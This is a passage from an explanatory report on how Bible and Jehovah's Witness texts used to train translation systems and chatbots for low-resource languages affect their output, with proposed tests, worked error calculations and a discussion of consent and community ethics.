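The calculation changes when the system translates from English. Suppose "devil" occurs 1,200 times, matched 950 times with the deity's name and 250 times with another word, such as *bìlísì*. The 250 examples need a weight of only a little over 3.8 to outweigh the other 950, so a correction that works in one direction can fail in the other.

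Real systems depart from these counts mainly because they also use the rest of the sentence. Suppose 40 of the 50 examples that keep the name are about shrines or sacrifices, but only 10 of the 950 "devil" examples are. In sentences on those subjects, the name outnumbers "devil" by 40 to 10 without any extra weight, while in all other sentences "devil" outnumbers the name by 940 to 10. A developer who tested only sentences about shrines would miss the problem.

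Neural systems also share what they learn between words and languages, so English articles about Èṣù might help a large model keep the name even if its Yorùbá text is almost entirely scripture. The effect of extra weight is less predictable than in the calculation, because a system can memorise a few repeated sentences without learning a general rule. Chatbots often choose among likely words partly at random, so a rarer translation may appear in only some answers. However, Sayeedi, Alam and colleagues (2025) note in *Ready to Translate, Not to Represent?* that earlier research has found language models amplifying biases in their training data.

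### Words that speakers have made their own

A word's history does not decide whether a model should use it. The Yorùbá word for prayer, *àdúrà*, came from Arabic through Hausa, and Muslims used it first. Charles Gollmer, a German missionary who reviewed Crowther's work in 1847, suggested *ìbẹ̀bẹ̀*, "begging", instead. Nickel thinks Gollmer wanted to avoid the association with Islam. But people already knew *àdúrà*, and it prevailed. In the early twentieth century, an important group of Yorùbá churches took the name Aladura, "one who prays". A checker who marked *àdúrà* as foreign would be rejecting an established Yorùbá word.

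Missionaries had to invent the Yorùbá term for the Holy Spirit. Crowther combined *ẹ̀mí*, "breath" or "life", with *mímọ́*, "clean" or "pure", a word that Muslims already used to describe God. The phrase probably sounded strange to those who first heard it, but Yorùbá Christians have long since adopted it.

Èṣù is a harder case because different communities use the name differently. Nickel writes in *Spreading which word?* that the missionaries' choice to use the name for the devil backfired because it let converts keep part of their old beliefs. The devil became more important in Yorùbá Christianity than the missionaries wanted. For many Christians today, *Èṣù* is the Yorùbá word for the devil, and a system that never translated it as "devil" would mistranslate their sermons.

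Members of a single religion can also disagree. *Translating the Hebrew Name יהוה into the Yoruba language of Nigeria* proposes *Olódùmarè* instead of *Olúwa* ("lord" or "master") for the divine name in the Old Testament, so that no Yorùbá reader can misunderstand it. Gollmer had worried in 1847 that *Olúwa* could also mean a human master.

To find out whether speakers have adopted a word, an auditor can look for it in songs, novels, messages and other text that speakers wrote for one another. A term that occurs only in translated religious publications probably comes from those publications rather than from speakers' own usage. If it also occurs in original writing, the auditor should check which communities use it and whether the people it describes accept it. English terms need the same care. Bachmann (2021), in *African Witchcraft and Religion Among the Yoruba*, reports that some Nigerians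 call themselves witches and want public recognition of witchcraft as a religion, so "witch" is not always an accusation.

### Running a term check

The first step is to make a list of terms with speakers of several faiths. For Yorùbá, this would include followers of the traditional religion, Muslims, Witnesses and other Christians. Each person should work alone at first, listing names of deities, spirits, rituals and religious leaders, with the English translations they would accept. If a Christian and an Èṣù worshipper give different answers, both should go on the list. Thirty to fifty terms are enough for a first check, and some should be unrelated to the known disputes, to help find unexpected problems.

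The next step is to place each term in several sentences. Speakers should write these themselves, because sentences translated from English may bring in the very wording under test. For *Èṣù*, the set might look like this, though the speakers should decide which translations are acceptable:

| Sentence about | Likely speaker | Acceptable English for *Èṣù* |
|---|---|---|
| An offering left at a crossroads | Èṣù worshipper | Èṣù |
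| Jesus resisting temptation | Pastor | the devil, Satan |
| The refusal to bow to Adam | Imam | Satan, Iblis |
| Two friends who quarrel over a colour | Grandmother telling a story | Èṣù |
| A man named Èṣùbíyìí | Anyone | the name unchanged |

The story of the two friends matters most because nothing in it points to Christianity or Islam, so if the system writes "the devil" there, that is its default word.

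The checker should repeat the sentences with different spellings. *Natural language processing for African languages* points out that Yorùbá text online, even on news sites, often lacks accents and dots. A system might have learned to keep *Èṣù* but still translate *Esu* as "Satan". Capital letters can matter too. Crowther's 1853 translation of Genesis 3:5 uses *ọlọrun* with a small letter for "gods", but the same word with a capital means God. Some engineers convert all their training text to lower case, which removes that difference.

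Each term then needs testing in both directions, with separate sentences for each direction, because translating a Yorùbá sentence into English and back can hide a mistranslation. If the system turns *Èṣù* into "devil" and then "devil" back into *Èṣù*, the original word returns even though the English sentence described a woman leaving an offering for the devil.

The translations into the small language should also include disputed Christian terms. If the system translates an English sentence about a wooden cross on a church roof using the Witnesses' word for a torture stake, its vocabulary probably comes from their publications. The sentence should not quote a Bible verse, because the system may have memorised a particular translation of it.

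Chatbots can give different answers to the same request, so the checker should run each sentence many times, each in a new conversation. Even if "devil" never appears in 10 runs, the chatbot could still produce it up to about a quarter of the time. After 30 runs without it, that limit falls to about 10%. An ordinary translation service usually gives the same answer until the company updates it. The checker should record the date and version and run the list again after every update, because a single test would miss a change like Google Translate's relapse after 2016.

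As in a general translation test, speakers should judge the results blind. They can mark each translation as acceptable, misleading or unclear, and say whom it would mislead. Hutchinson asks whether translation errors from models trained on sacred texts could spread misinformation or hate speech about religion. A worshipper of Èṣù may well see harm in a translation that a Christian reader would not notice.

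Software can reduce these judges' work but shouldn't replace them. Sayeedi and colleagues built a program that looks for religious and other sensitive words that appear in a translation but not in the human reference, or the other way round. It would detect the added "Jehova" in the Èdó example if the name were on its word list. But it flags a translation only if a similarity score for the two sentences is also below 0.75, and a long sentence with one wrong name could score higher. Because it compares the translation only with the reference, it would also miss an error that appears in both, such as "Satan" for *Èṣù*. They tested it on 24 translation directions, none involving an African language.

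## Testing what a model says about religion

Training on religious text could put biblical names into a model's sentences about everyday life. It could lead the model to make unattributed statements, which assert a religious claim as fact instead of attributing it to the people who believe it. It could also make the model's output hostile to other religions or leave the model able to say little about them. Each effect needs its own test, because a model can show one without the others. For example, a chatbot that keeps biblical names out of recipes could still tell a grieving user, as fact, that the dead are conscious of nothing, a Jehovah's Witness belief that many other Christians don't share.

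### Biblical names in everyday sentences

The best-documented example is in Twi. *Contextual Text Embeddings for Twi* introduced two families of models in 2021, ABENA and BAKO. For ABENA, researchers from NLP Ghana took multilingual BERT, which had already been trained on more than 100 languages, and trained it further on the Twi part of JW300. They then continued the training on the Asante Bible to make a version for the Asante dialect. They trained BAKO from scratch on the Twi text alone.

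These models fill in blanks rather than hold conversations. The team published the five most likely completions for each of two sentences. None of the five for "This situation made my father ___" was religious. The five for "This presented a difficult problem for ___" were *me*, *Adam*, *him*, *the house* and *Satan*. The team called this a strong religious bias, attributed it at least partly to the training text and warned users to keep it in mind. The published code runs a smaller version of ABENA trained on JW300 without the Asante Bible. The team did not publish any completions from BAKO.

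Lignos, Holley and colleagues (2022), in *Toward More Meaningful Resources for Lower-resourced Languages*, took the examples as a sign of "a low level of generalization beyond religious data". They also wrote that the model frequently produces biblical names, but two names in ten completions can't establish how often it does so. The Twi team didn't report how multilingual BERT filled the same blanks before they trained it on JW300, so it is unclear how much the magazines changed its completions.

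The model's vocabulary may also have favoured the names. The model can fill each blank with only one vocabulary entry, and this version of ABENA kept the vocabulary of multilingual BERT, which was not trained on any Ghanaian language. *Adam* and *Satan* evidently have their own entries. Many Twi nouns and Ghanaian first names are probably split into several entries, in which case they could never fill the blank.

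A better test would take a few hundred sentences from Twi conversation or news, blank out one word in each, and count the religious names among the top five completions. Running the same sentences through multilingual BERT would show what the Twi training added. BAKO would be a useful second comparison, although its design and vocabulary also differ.

A speech project that Meta published in 2023 found much less religious bias. Its researchers built speech recognition for over 1,000 languages, largely from recordings of people reading the New Testament, and checked whether the models inserted religious words when transcribing other speech. They couldn't find speakers for most of the languages, so they used a program to list every word at least twice as frequent in the religious training text as in Common Crawl. The models then transcribed recordings of people reading Wikipedia text in 51 languages.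 On average, the listed words' share of the output was 0.7 percentage points higher than for models trained on similar Wikipedia recordings, which the researchers considered a slight bias.

Many of the listed words had nothing to do with religion. The English list included *you*, *that* and *they*, and a Mongolian speaker judged most of the Mongolian words to be general vocabulary. In Persian, only two were religious: *Jesus* and a word for spirit or ghost. The Bible-trained model produced them in four places in the whole test, and the comparison model never did. The Bible-trained model also wrote the Persian word for *hand* 15 times more often than the comparison model, an effect that a manually compiled list of religious terms would probably have missed.

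Hutchinson objects that the analysis is described in little detail and compares the models only with a dataset based on English-language Wikipedia. He also notes that the project had few native speakers to consult. Speech recognition transcribes what someone said, which leaves little room for bias, whereas a chatbot generates its own text. The test is therefore reasonable evidence that scripture does little harm to transcription in these 51 languages, but weak evidence about chatbots. The word lists would also work badly in the smallest languages, because so much of their text in Common Crawl comes from the Bible that religious words would hardly stand out.

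### Doctrine stated as fact

Nobody appears to have published a study of what a model writes about religion in a language where most of the text comes from the Witnesses. Such a model might plausibly make unattributed statements.

A model trained mostly on magazines for believers may state their teachings as fact, mainly because the magazines seldom attribute those teachings with phrases like "Witnesses believe". *ParCourE* (2021), which describes a tool for exploring a large Bible corpus, cautions that the Bible contains strong views, for example on divorce and homosexuality, that people do not generally share. Lignos and colleagues are especially concerned about a religious text's opinions when most speakers of the language follow a different religion. Neither group measured an effect on a model's statements.

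Some related evidence comes from English. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) reports that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, linked the word "God" strongly to Christian text. Its suggested explanations include a high proportion of Christian text in the training data and the large amount of Bible translation online. These explanations are untested, since testing them would have required training another model on different text.

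The closest test in two languages is about Islam. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (2025) tested models in Arabic and English on Islamic rulings from each of the four main Sunni schools of law. The schools differ, so a model that presents one school's ruling as the only one misleads followers of the others. The study also tested whether the models declined to answer when they should. GPT-4o was the most accurate, but Gemini and Fanar were better at declining. Every model did worse in Arabic despite the enormous body of Islamic writing in that language, so having plenty of religious text in a language evidently doesn't guarantee accurate answers about that religion.

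### Hostile and missing accounts of religions

Researchers have measured language models' hostility toward religions mostly in English. Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021), in *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, showed that GPT-3 often completed sentences about Muslims with references to violence. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) reports that 66% of GPT-3's completions about Muslims referred to violence, compared with 5% to 15% for other religions.

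Israelsen and colleagues tested newer models for a less obvious kind of unequal treatment. They wrote to 20 models in English, posing as someone who had belonged to one religion all their life and now felt drawn to another. The messages covered every possible move between 14 groups, including atheists and agnostics, for a total of 182 messages per model and 3,640 answers. GPT-5.4 rated each answer from 1 (strongly discourages the move) to 7 (strongly encourages it). A model that treated a religion evenly would support joining and leaving it to the same degree.

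Nearly all the models discouraged people from joining the Jehovah's Witnesses and encouraged them to leave. The odds that a model would encourage leaving were 58% higher for the Witnesses than for Catholics, and the odds that it would encourage joining were 67% lower. For example, when a Jewish user considered becoming a Witness, Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned that former members report serious psychological harm from leaving. On average, the models treated Catholicism, the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism most favourably.

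Israelsen and colleagues don't claim that every such difference is a bias, since a model might be responding to how much commitment a religion requires or how joining would affect someone's family. Most of the researchers work at Brigham Young University, which belongs to the Latter-day Saints, one of the groups in the test. They compared GPT-5.4's ratings of 28 answers with those of six people and found close agreement, but they did this check only in English. They leave other languages and folk religions to future work.

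Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, tested how often models leave religion out of their answers. They asked 27 models 150 everyday questions, such as how to practise forgiveness or whether friends may lie to each other. An answer earned full marks if it mentioned any religion, religious practice or religious leader. The average score was 0.084 out of 1, so about 8% of answers mentioned religion. The printed examples are in English. Many of the questions came from real chats in various languages, but the researchers translated these, so the models probably saw only English.

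The 8% figure exaggerates how far models fall short of what people expect, because the questions were chosen for showing a large gap. The researchers asked 1,125 people in the United States whether they would expect answers to a pool of 343 questions to refer to religion, then kept the 150 questions on which people and models differed most. The study also contradicts itself about grief. Its results section says models mentioned religion relatively often on that theme, but its discussion lists grief among the lowest-scoring topics.

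In a small language, it may matter more which religions a model mentions. Under the scoring rule used by Wingate and colleagues, an answer about grief that draws only on Witness teaching would get the same mark as one that also describes Muslim and traditional mourning. Anyone adapting the test should record every religion an answer mentions, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score while ignoring the religion of most of its users.

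### Local text or English

If a chatbot stated doctrine as fact in a small language, the obvious explanation would be that it learned the doctrine from religious text in that language. It could also have learned the doctrine from English text, through cross-lingual transfer, and only the wording from the local text.

The conversion study suggests a way to tell these explanations apart. In English, chatbots tend to discourage people from joining the Witnesses. If a chatbot's views come from English text, it should do the same in Tuvaluan, perhaps using the Witnesses' own terms. If they come from Watchtower text, it should be more encouraging.

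For now, the best evidence that opinions transfer between languages concerns politics. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) compared models' opinions before and after further training on English data to align their views. Opinions were almost the same across languages at both stages, which suggests that English training carries over to the others. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested 14 languages and found larger shifts between them, often of 0.5 to 0.8 points on a political compass. But a model asked to answer as a left-wing libertarian usually stayed closer to that part of the compass than to the authoritarian right, whatever the language. Languages with less training text didn't consistently shift the results more than French or German did.

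All of these languages have far more text than Tuvaluan. A better comparison is Romansh, a Swiss language with only tens of thousands of speakers, although it has official status and its own broadcasting. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked eight models how they would vote on Swiss ballot questions in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes, and Mistral did so on 50.0%. Mistral voted yes 17% of the time in German. In Romansh, it refused to answer 42% of the questions and voted yes on 82% of those it answered. If its refusals counted as no, the Romansh figure would be about 48%, still well above the 17% in German. How far a model's views carry over between languages may therefore depend on the model as much as on the language.

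Models seem less consistent on culture than on politics. In *MMA-ASIA* (2025), Claude's answers to questions about Mongolian culture matched in Mongolian and English only 65.2% of the time, and no open model reached 50%. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) also reports that models answer cultural questions less consistently in languages with less text. The paper describes this as an association, because it compared only eight languages, and those with less text also differ in script, region and translation quality.

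Neither result establishes where a model's religious views come from. A model can give different answers in Mongolian because it has less information or misinterprets the question, even if it hasn't learned a different view from Mongolian text. Matching answers don't prove that the view came from English either, since the training data may include the same Witness article in both languages.

After a chatbot has learned from ordinary text, developers also train it in how to respond. Israelsen and colleagues suspect that this later training largely explains why models treat religions differently, because differences between models accounted for more than a third of the variation in their scores. If developers do most of this training in English, it may carry over less reliably to Twi than to French.

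The answer probably also depends on the kind of model. BAKO was trained only on Twi, so its output could not reflect views transferred from English. A large chatbot's training data contains far more about the Trinity in English than in Twi, so what it writes on that subject is more likely to be transferred from English. English text may help less with a local shrine if the few texts about it come from missionaries.

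### A test in two languages

A builder can check whether a model's answers differ between languages by asking it 40 questions, eight each on the Trinity, ancestors, blood transfusion, Islam and local religion. Asking each question 10 times in the small language and 10 times in English, with a new conversation each time, produces 800 answers.

Native speakers should write the questions in the small language and then agree on English versions, watching for words that a Bible translation has given a second meaning, such as a word for ancestors that the translation also uses for demons. The questions should leave it to the model to say who holds a belief. A model can answer "Is Jesus God?" by asserting a doctrine or by saying who believes it, whereas "What do Catholics believe about Jesus?" already names the believers.

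The questions on blood should separate medicine from belief. Whether a transfusion can save someone who has lost a lot of blood doesn't depend on the language of the question. But *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) points out that researchers usually assume, without proving it, that medical answers should match across languages. Coders should not treat every difference as an error, because advice on what a doctor should do when a patient refuses blood, for instance, might reasonably vary with local law.

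Native speakers then code each answer for attribution and for its tone toward the religion or belief in question. These invented answers show how the coding might work:

| Answer | Attribution | Tone |
|---|---|---|
| Jehovah's Witnesses believe that God forbids blood transfusions. | Attributed | Neutral |
| God forbids blood transfusions. | Unattributed | Neutral |
| Our ancestors protect us. | Unattributed | Favourable |
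| The ancestors are demons who deceive people. | Unattributed | Hostile |
| Muslims pray five times a day. | No doctrinal claim | Neutral |

The same rule should apply to denials. A model that outputs "There are no spirits" also gives one view on a religious question without attributing it to anyone.

At least two people should code each answer without seeing each other's decisions. They should be fluent in both languages and code the English answers too, because using a stricter group for English could make the results differ even if the answers didn't. It also helps if the coders belong to different religions, because a believer may not notice when an answer states a familiar doctrine without saying who believes it.

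Translating the answers into English by machine before coding them could ruin the comparison. The software might drop a short phrase or word ending that means "they say", which would turn an attributed belief into an unattributed one. It might also replace a deity's name with "Satan" and make a neutral answer look hostile. Because the software would translate only the answers in the small language, its mistakes would look like a difference between the languages. It may have learned those mistakes from the same religious text.

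Asking a chatbot to code the original answers isn't a safe alternative. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) reports that, under one set of instructions, GPT-5.2 was 26 percentage points more accurate at judging values in its best language than in its worst. Chatbots can also differ from human readers in English. In the conversion study, GPT-5.4's ratings of answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro differed from people's ratings by 0.8 points on average, mainly because of answers that suggested combining two religions.

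### Calculating the margin of error

Suppose the coders find unattributed statements in 30% of the 400 answers in the small language and in 10% of the 400 answers in English. These rates are invented. The difference is 20 percentage points, and the usual formula for the 95% margin of error gives

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 400 + 0.1 × 0.9 / 400) ≈ 0.054

or about 5 points either way. The difference would then probably be between 15 and 25 points.

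This range is too narrow because the formula assumes that all the answers are independent, but ten answers to the same question tend to be similar. In the extreme case, the model does the same thing every time it gets a particular question, so asking it 10 times gives no more information than asking it once. The 30% would then come from 12 questions that always produce an unattributed statement and 28 that never do, and the 10% would come from four questions that always do.

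The tester can allow for this by calculating the difference between the two languages separately for each question. The margin of error is then

1.96 × *s* / √40

where *s* is the standard deviation of the 40 differences. In the extreme case, suppose the four questions that produce unattributed statements in English are among the 12 that do so in the small language. Eight questions then differ by 100 points and the other 32 don't differ at all, so *s* is about 0.41. The margin is about 13 points, which puts the difference anywhere from 7 to 33 points. If the four English questions are not among the 12, the margin is about 19 points, and the range extends nearly to zero.

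Real answers will usually vary somewhat, so the margin will often be larger than 5 points but smaller than in these extreme cases. A tester limited to 800 answers should use more questions and repeat each one less often. With 80 questions, each answered five times in each language, the 13-point margin would fall to about 9. Each topic would still have only 16 questions, too few for a firm conclusion about how the model treats Islam, for example.

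### Training with and without the religious text

Even a large difference between the model's answers in different languages wouldn't prove that religious text caused it. The model was also trained on less text in the small language, and may have had less training in how to answer sensitive questions in that language. If most speakers share a religion, their own writing may also state its beliefs as fact.

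To isolate the effect of the religious text, researchers have to train a model with and without it while keeping everything else the same. They could start from copies of one multilingual model and continue training one copy on all the available text in the small language and a second on the same text without the religious publications. The second copy would train on less text, which alone might change its answers. A third copy should therefore train on a random sample of the full text, equal in size to the non-religious part. Comparing the second and third copies would show the effect of the religious content. Each version needs several training runs, since models trained on identical text can still differ by chance.

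The researchers would then ask every version the 40 questions. If the model made fewer unattributed statements when trained without the religious text, that text was probably influencing its claims. If the rate stayed the same and only the vocabulary changed, transfer from other languages would be a better explanation. The results could also differ by topic. For example, what the model writes about the Trinity might come mostly from English text, and what it writes about ancestors mostly from local text.

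Outsiders can't retrain a commercial chatbot this way, but a university could run the experiment on a small open model. The experiment would need a language with a fair amount of secular text, such as Yorùbá, because a model that loses nine-tenths of its training text in a language may no longer be able to answer the questions. A small model might carry over less of what it learned in English than a large one, so the result might overstate the influence of local text on the chatbots people use.

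## Deciding whether to use religious text

Builders can test how religious text changes a system, but they still have to decide whether better translations justify using text that some speakers associate with missionaries. Researchers have argued for using it, limiting it to religious work, asking permission and disclosing its use, or leaving it out.

### Using whatever text exists

Without religious text, speakers of some languages would get no translation system at all. A nurse who can't speak a patient's language may prefer a rough translation to none, and the longest text in that language may be a New Testament. Bible translators usually take great care, and many speakers regard the translation as their own. Mager et al. (2023) note in *Ethical Considerations for Machine Translation of Indigenous Languages* that, after earlier colonisation, many communities were already Christian when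 translators gave them scripture in their own language.

In *Quantifying the Ethical Dilemma of Using Culturally Toxic Training Data*, Domingues, Pinhanez and colleagues (2024) measured what a builder gains from using religious text. They built translators into English from Guarani Mbya, a language spoken by about 8,000 people, mostly in southern and south-eastern Brazil. They further trained an existing German–English system on 6,340 New Testament verses, on 3,155 sentence pairs from a dictionary, traditional stories and teaching materials, or on both. They call the Bible "culturally toxic" in this setting because of its part in the violent conversion of Indigenous peoples, though they acknowledge that some Indigenous people hold it sacred. The table shows average BLEU scores.

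| Training text | Everyday test | Bible test |
|---|---|---|
| Bible | 7 | 24 |
| Dictionary and stories | 11 | 3 |
| Bible first, then dictionary and stories | 15 | 11 |
| Both together | 15 | 28 |

Adding the Bible raised the everyday score by about a third, to 15. That is still low, and the best system turned "is your father at home?" into "your father is?". The everyday sentences were more useful than the verses, since half as many produced a higher score. Increasing the everyday pairs from 1,500 to about 3,000 raised the score from 8 to 11. If that trend continued, another 3,000 or so would help nearly as much as the New Testament did. A team that can pay speakers to translate for a few months may have an alternative to scripture.

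A community might also prefer a tool that doesn't need translated sentences. *Harnessing the Power of Artificial Intelligence to Vitalize* (2024) describes work with Indigenous communities in Brazil on writing aids of this kind, such as spell-checkers and next-word predictors.

Domingues and colleagues also checked how often biblical wording appeared where it didn't belong. They read all 300 everyday translations from the system trained on both kinds of text and marked 14 (4.7%) as possible cases. Two were obvious because they contained the name Jesus. In one, "he killed three tapirs" became "he killed three of the jesus". In a less obvious case, "but his foot stuck too" became "once again he washed his feet", which sounds biblical.

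Some of the others are doubtful. One contains the phrase "adjective subordinate prayer". The Portuguese word *oração* means both "prayer" and "clause", so the phrase is almost certainly a mistranslated grammar label from the dictionary, which the researchers had put through a commercial Portuguese–English translator. The researchers give no equivalent count for the system trained without the Bible, so it is unclear how many of the 14 would have appeared anyway.

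### Leaving it out

Domingues and colleagues leave the final decision to the Guarani Mbya community, but they advise against releasing the better translator, whose training data included the Bible, to the general public. They would instead release the one trained without the Bible and improve it gradually. If people urgently needed a translator, the researchers would offer the better one to community members who understood the risks, and monitor its output.

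Gonçalves, Cavalin and Pinhanez (2025), in *Exploring Performance Variations in Finetuned Translators of Ultra-Low Resource Languages*, left out all religious datasets because of Christianity's role in colonial history and the risk of religious bias in the output. They also obtained consent from every author whose work they used. Their translator from Guarani Mbya into Portuguese reached a chrF score of 40.2 with 3,319 sentence pairs. The score for Nheengatu, a related language with an active community of writers, was 66.9 with 6,699 pairs and 41.4 with only 500.

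These scores suggest that builders can sometimes do without scripture, but the scores may be too high because the test sentences came from the same sources as the training text. Gonçalves and colleagues also didn't train a version with the Bible, so they couldn't measure how much quality they lost by leaving it out. In the earlier experiment, leaving it out lowered the score by 4 BLEU points.

Domingues and colleagues quote a California Indian writer who called "the bottle and the bible" two tools of genocide. Someone who holds that view could object to a machine translator trained on a missionary Bible even if its output never contained a biblical phrase.

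But excluding scripture doesn't remove every connection with missionaries. The Guarani Mbya dictionary that both studies used is in the online archive of SIL International, the Bible translation organisation. NLLB-200, the pretrained model that Gonçalves and colleagues started from, was probably trained on some Bible text too. A general rule against scripture would also give Christian speakers a weaker system because outsiders disapproved of a book that those speakers value. The argument for excluding scripture is therefore much stronger when speakers make it than when researchers decide for them.

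### What speakers and believers have said

Mager and colleagues surveyed 22 language activists, teachers and community leaders from Indigenous peoples of the Americas, including speakers of Quechua, Nahuatl and Zapotec. Most thought machine translation would benefit their language. When asked which subjects it would be damaging to translate by machine, most named none, and the next most common answer was religion. Some feared that a system would reveal ceremonial secrets, and others worried about the influence of Western religions. Fourteen people welcomed the translation of texts about medicine and health, although one answer included the topic among the subjects to avoid.

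From this, Mager and colleagues recommend that researchers consult a community before using its Bible translation, and avoid the Bible when they can't have a close relationship with each community, as in a project covering hundreds of languages. The survey answers don't fully support this recommendation. The question was about subjects to translate, and people who want to protect a healer's songs may have no opinion on whether a machine translator learns grammar from Luke. Mager and colleagues also found participants through project websites, personal contacts and social media, so the survey is good evidence that some speakers have religious concerns, but it can't show how common those concerns are.

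One of the researchers has seen such a conflict in his own community of Zoquipan, in the Mexican state of Nayarit, where Christians' use of an SIL-translated Bible set off a dispute. Hutchinson cites research on other communities that used the translations to help maintain a threatened language, and on the Anindilyakwa people of northern Australia, who reinterpreted the missions' Christianity.

A community that accepts a translation may not accept every use of it. Hutchinson mentions Bible recordings in Kanien'kéha, the Mohawk language, that are still subject to the community's customs about the voices of people who have died. A developer who treated the recordings as ordinary audio could break those customs without realising it.

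Meta researchers who used recordings of the New Testament in a 2023 speech project consulted Christian ethicists and concluded that most Christians would not consider the New Testament too sacred for machine learning. They added that this isn't true of every religious text, giving the example of the Quran, which originally was not supposed to be translated.

The consultation is useful evidence of how Christians might feel, but it doesn't show whether speakers who follow other religions would object, or whether the people who read the text aloud had agreed to the use of their recordings. Pine (2026) objects to the lack of consent from the people recorded in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Indigenous Language Revitalization*, written with the First Peoples' Cultural Council of British Columbia and the Endangered Languages Project. Meta built synthetic voices for four Indigenous languages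 of Canada from recordings by the publisher Faith Comes By Hearing, apparently against the publisher's terms, and released them without the knowledge or permission of the people whose voices it had used.

### Keeping scripture for religious work

A tool that drafts Bible translations needs scripture as training text, so the usual domain mismatch largely disappears. *The eBible Corpus* reports that Bible translation is under way in over 3,000 languages with very little text. Its tests roughly follow the order in which translators work. In one test, a model trained on a finished translation of Mark drafted Romans, a difficult book that is often translated late. BLEU scores ranged from 7.0 to 23.2 across eight language pairs, and rose to between 12.8 and 30.0 when the training text was the whole New Testament except Romans and Revelation.

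Some critics object to the missionary purpose itself. Hutchinson discusses Makau Mutua, a Kenyan human rights scholar who argues that the encounter of Indigenous cultures with missionary Christianity and Islam amounts to cultural genocide. Mutua says freedom of religion can't work fairly in these encounters, partly because missionaries have made education and health care conditional on conversion. The term "cultural genocide" seems valid to Hutchinson in some cases but may be too strong where people have combined the new religion with their own.

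Who translates the text also matters. Mutua criticizes outsiders who come to convert people, and that criticism is much weaker when applied to a congregation that wants the Book of Romans in its own language.

Limiting the text to religious work also has a practical drawback. If the Bible is the only long text in the language, this rule may leave a speaker who needs to read a medicine label without a machine translator.

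### Consent and disclosure

Hutchinson argues that researchers treat religious text as ordinary data and ignore where it came from, though he doesn't reject its use. Translators often produced the text to attract followers, so a project that uses it can become involved in missionary work even if the project's output shows no bias. For example, if researchers buy translations from a missionary organisation, their money may help pay for its next campaign. He also asks whether the right people took part in making a dataset, whether the translators received fair pay and whether the people in the recordings consented.

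A common test of fairness is to choose rules as if one didn't know one's own religion. Hutchinson doubts that people can really put their background aside, so he asks researchers to state it. He describes himself as living in a secular, mostly English-speaking country and having no training in religious studies. His five recommendations are:

1. Discuss the ethics of religious data openly, including with members of the religions concerned.
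2. Consider more than one ethical theory, since adding up benefits and harms can hide questions about consent.
3. Study the particular risks of each use, such as offensive mistranslations.
4. Say whether the researchers belong to the religion and culture they are working with.
5. Learn the concerns of marginalised communities and put their needs first.

He found that researchers seldom do these things. None of the papers in his sample that tested translation systems on the Quran discussed the ethics of doing so, even though translating the Quran is controversial among Muslims.

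The recommendations would make a project's choices easier to see, but two teams could follow all five and reach opposite decisions about whether to use the same Bible, because Hutchinson leaves each project to weigh the benefits and harms. A patient using the finished system is also unlikely to see what a research paper discloses.

Pine sets a stricter standard, under which communities own the data and models, and developers must get consent before they start and throughout the project. Developers may not release a model openly without clear consent from a community language authority. This gives speakers the power to refuse, but Mager and colleagues point out that some communities have no central authority to ask. Open release needs particular caution because it is hard to undo. Lignos and colleagues warn that people will use a poor dataset whatever its makers intended, and people will probably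 also use a model despite a warning about its religious text.

About 80% of the translations in *The eBible Corpus* have licences that forbid sharing altered versions. A publisher of scripture may reasonably fear that altered verses will circulate under its name. The Jehovah's Witnesses might also dislike software that imitates their magazines but gets their teaching wrong.

These interests deserve weight, but a publisher can't consent on behalf of everyone who speaks the language and may welcome a use that many speakers oppose. Pine therefore asks developers how they obtain consent from both copyright holders and communities.

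### Five questions in order

A builder can work through the decision with these questions:

1. What is the system for?
2. Whose religion does the text represent?
3. What other text exists, or could speakers produce?
4. Who was asked, and could they refuse?
5. What harm would an error do, and to whom?

The purpose comes first because the same New Testament can be ideal for one tool and a last resort for another. The second question needs to be answered for the specific denomination, because most speakers of a language may be Christian while very few are Witnesses, as among users of Paraguayan Sign Language. Lignos and colleagues warn that such a mismatch calls for particular care, as does any task that religious bias could affect.

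Checking for secular text before consulting people can spare a community an unnecessary compromise, because if there is enough for the purpose, nobody has to decide whether to accept scripture. If there isn't, the builder should ask speakers, including some outside the religion, whether a system may learn from the religious text. A general question about sensitive subjects won't settle this. The builder should also be prepared to accept a refusal, since otherwise the consultation is only a formality.

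### A health translator in a mixed community

Suppose a clinic wants to translate between nurses and patients in a language whose speakers are 60% Christian, 25% Muslim and 15% followers of a traditional religion. The available text is a New Testament and 2,000 sentences from health leaflets. The numbers in this example are invented.

The New Testament suits this purpose badly. It lacks most medical terms and sometimes attributes illness to spirits. In Mark 9, a boy falls to the ground, foams at the mouth and goes rigid, and Jesus cures him by driving out a spirit. A system trained on that passage could plausibly describe a seizure in words that mean possession, though there seems to be no published test of this. *Awake!* has more medical vocabulary, but the Witnesses' teaching on blood and their refusal of permission for JW300 make it a poor choice.

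The New Testament reflects the religion of most patients, but the other 40% would depend on the translator too. The clinic should therefore first find out how many more medical sentences speakers could translate. It could also have them translate and check a few hundred fixed phrases, such as "Where does it hurt?", which staff could use without a translation model.

If that isn't enough, the clinic should consult patients and health workers from all three groups. To show them what they would gain from using the New Testament, the builder should train one version with it and one without, and have speakers check 500 clinic sentences from each. Suppose the version without it makes 75 dangerous errors and the version with it makes 45, four of which involve religious wording. The error rate falls from 15% to 9%, and the margin of error on that difference is about 4 percentage points, so the improvement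 is probably real.

On these figures, the New Testament makes the translator safer overall, and some people who dislike the source may accept it for that reason. If one group still refuses, the clinic can rely on the fixed phrases and human interpreters while it collects more medical text. Even if everyone agrees, 9% is far too high for staff to use the translator alone for diagnoses or drug doses. Pine cites unintelligible information that US federal emergency services sent out in Alaska Native languages, which people believed AI had translated. In a clinic, a translation could also be wrong but easy to understand, and a patient might follow it for that reason.

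If the clinic wanted a chatbot that answered health questions itself, it would have to reconsider whether to use religious text, because the chatbot could add advice based on doctrine.

### A scripture-drafting tool

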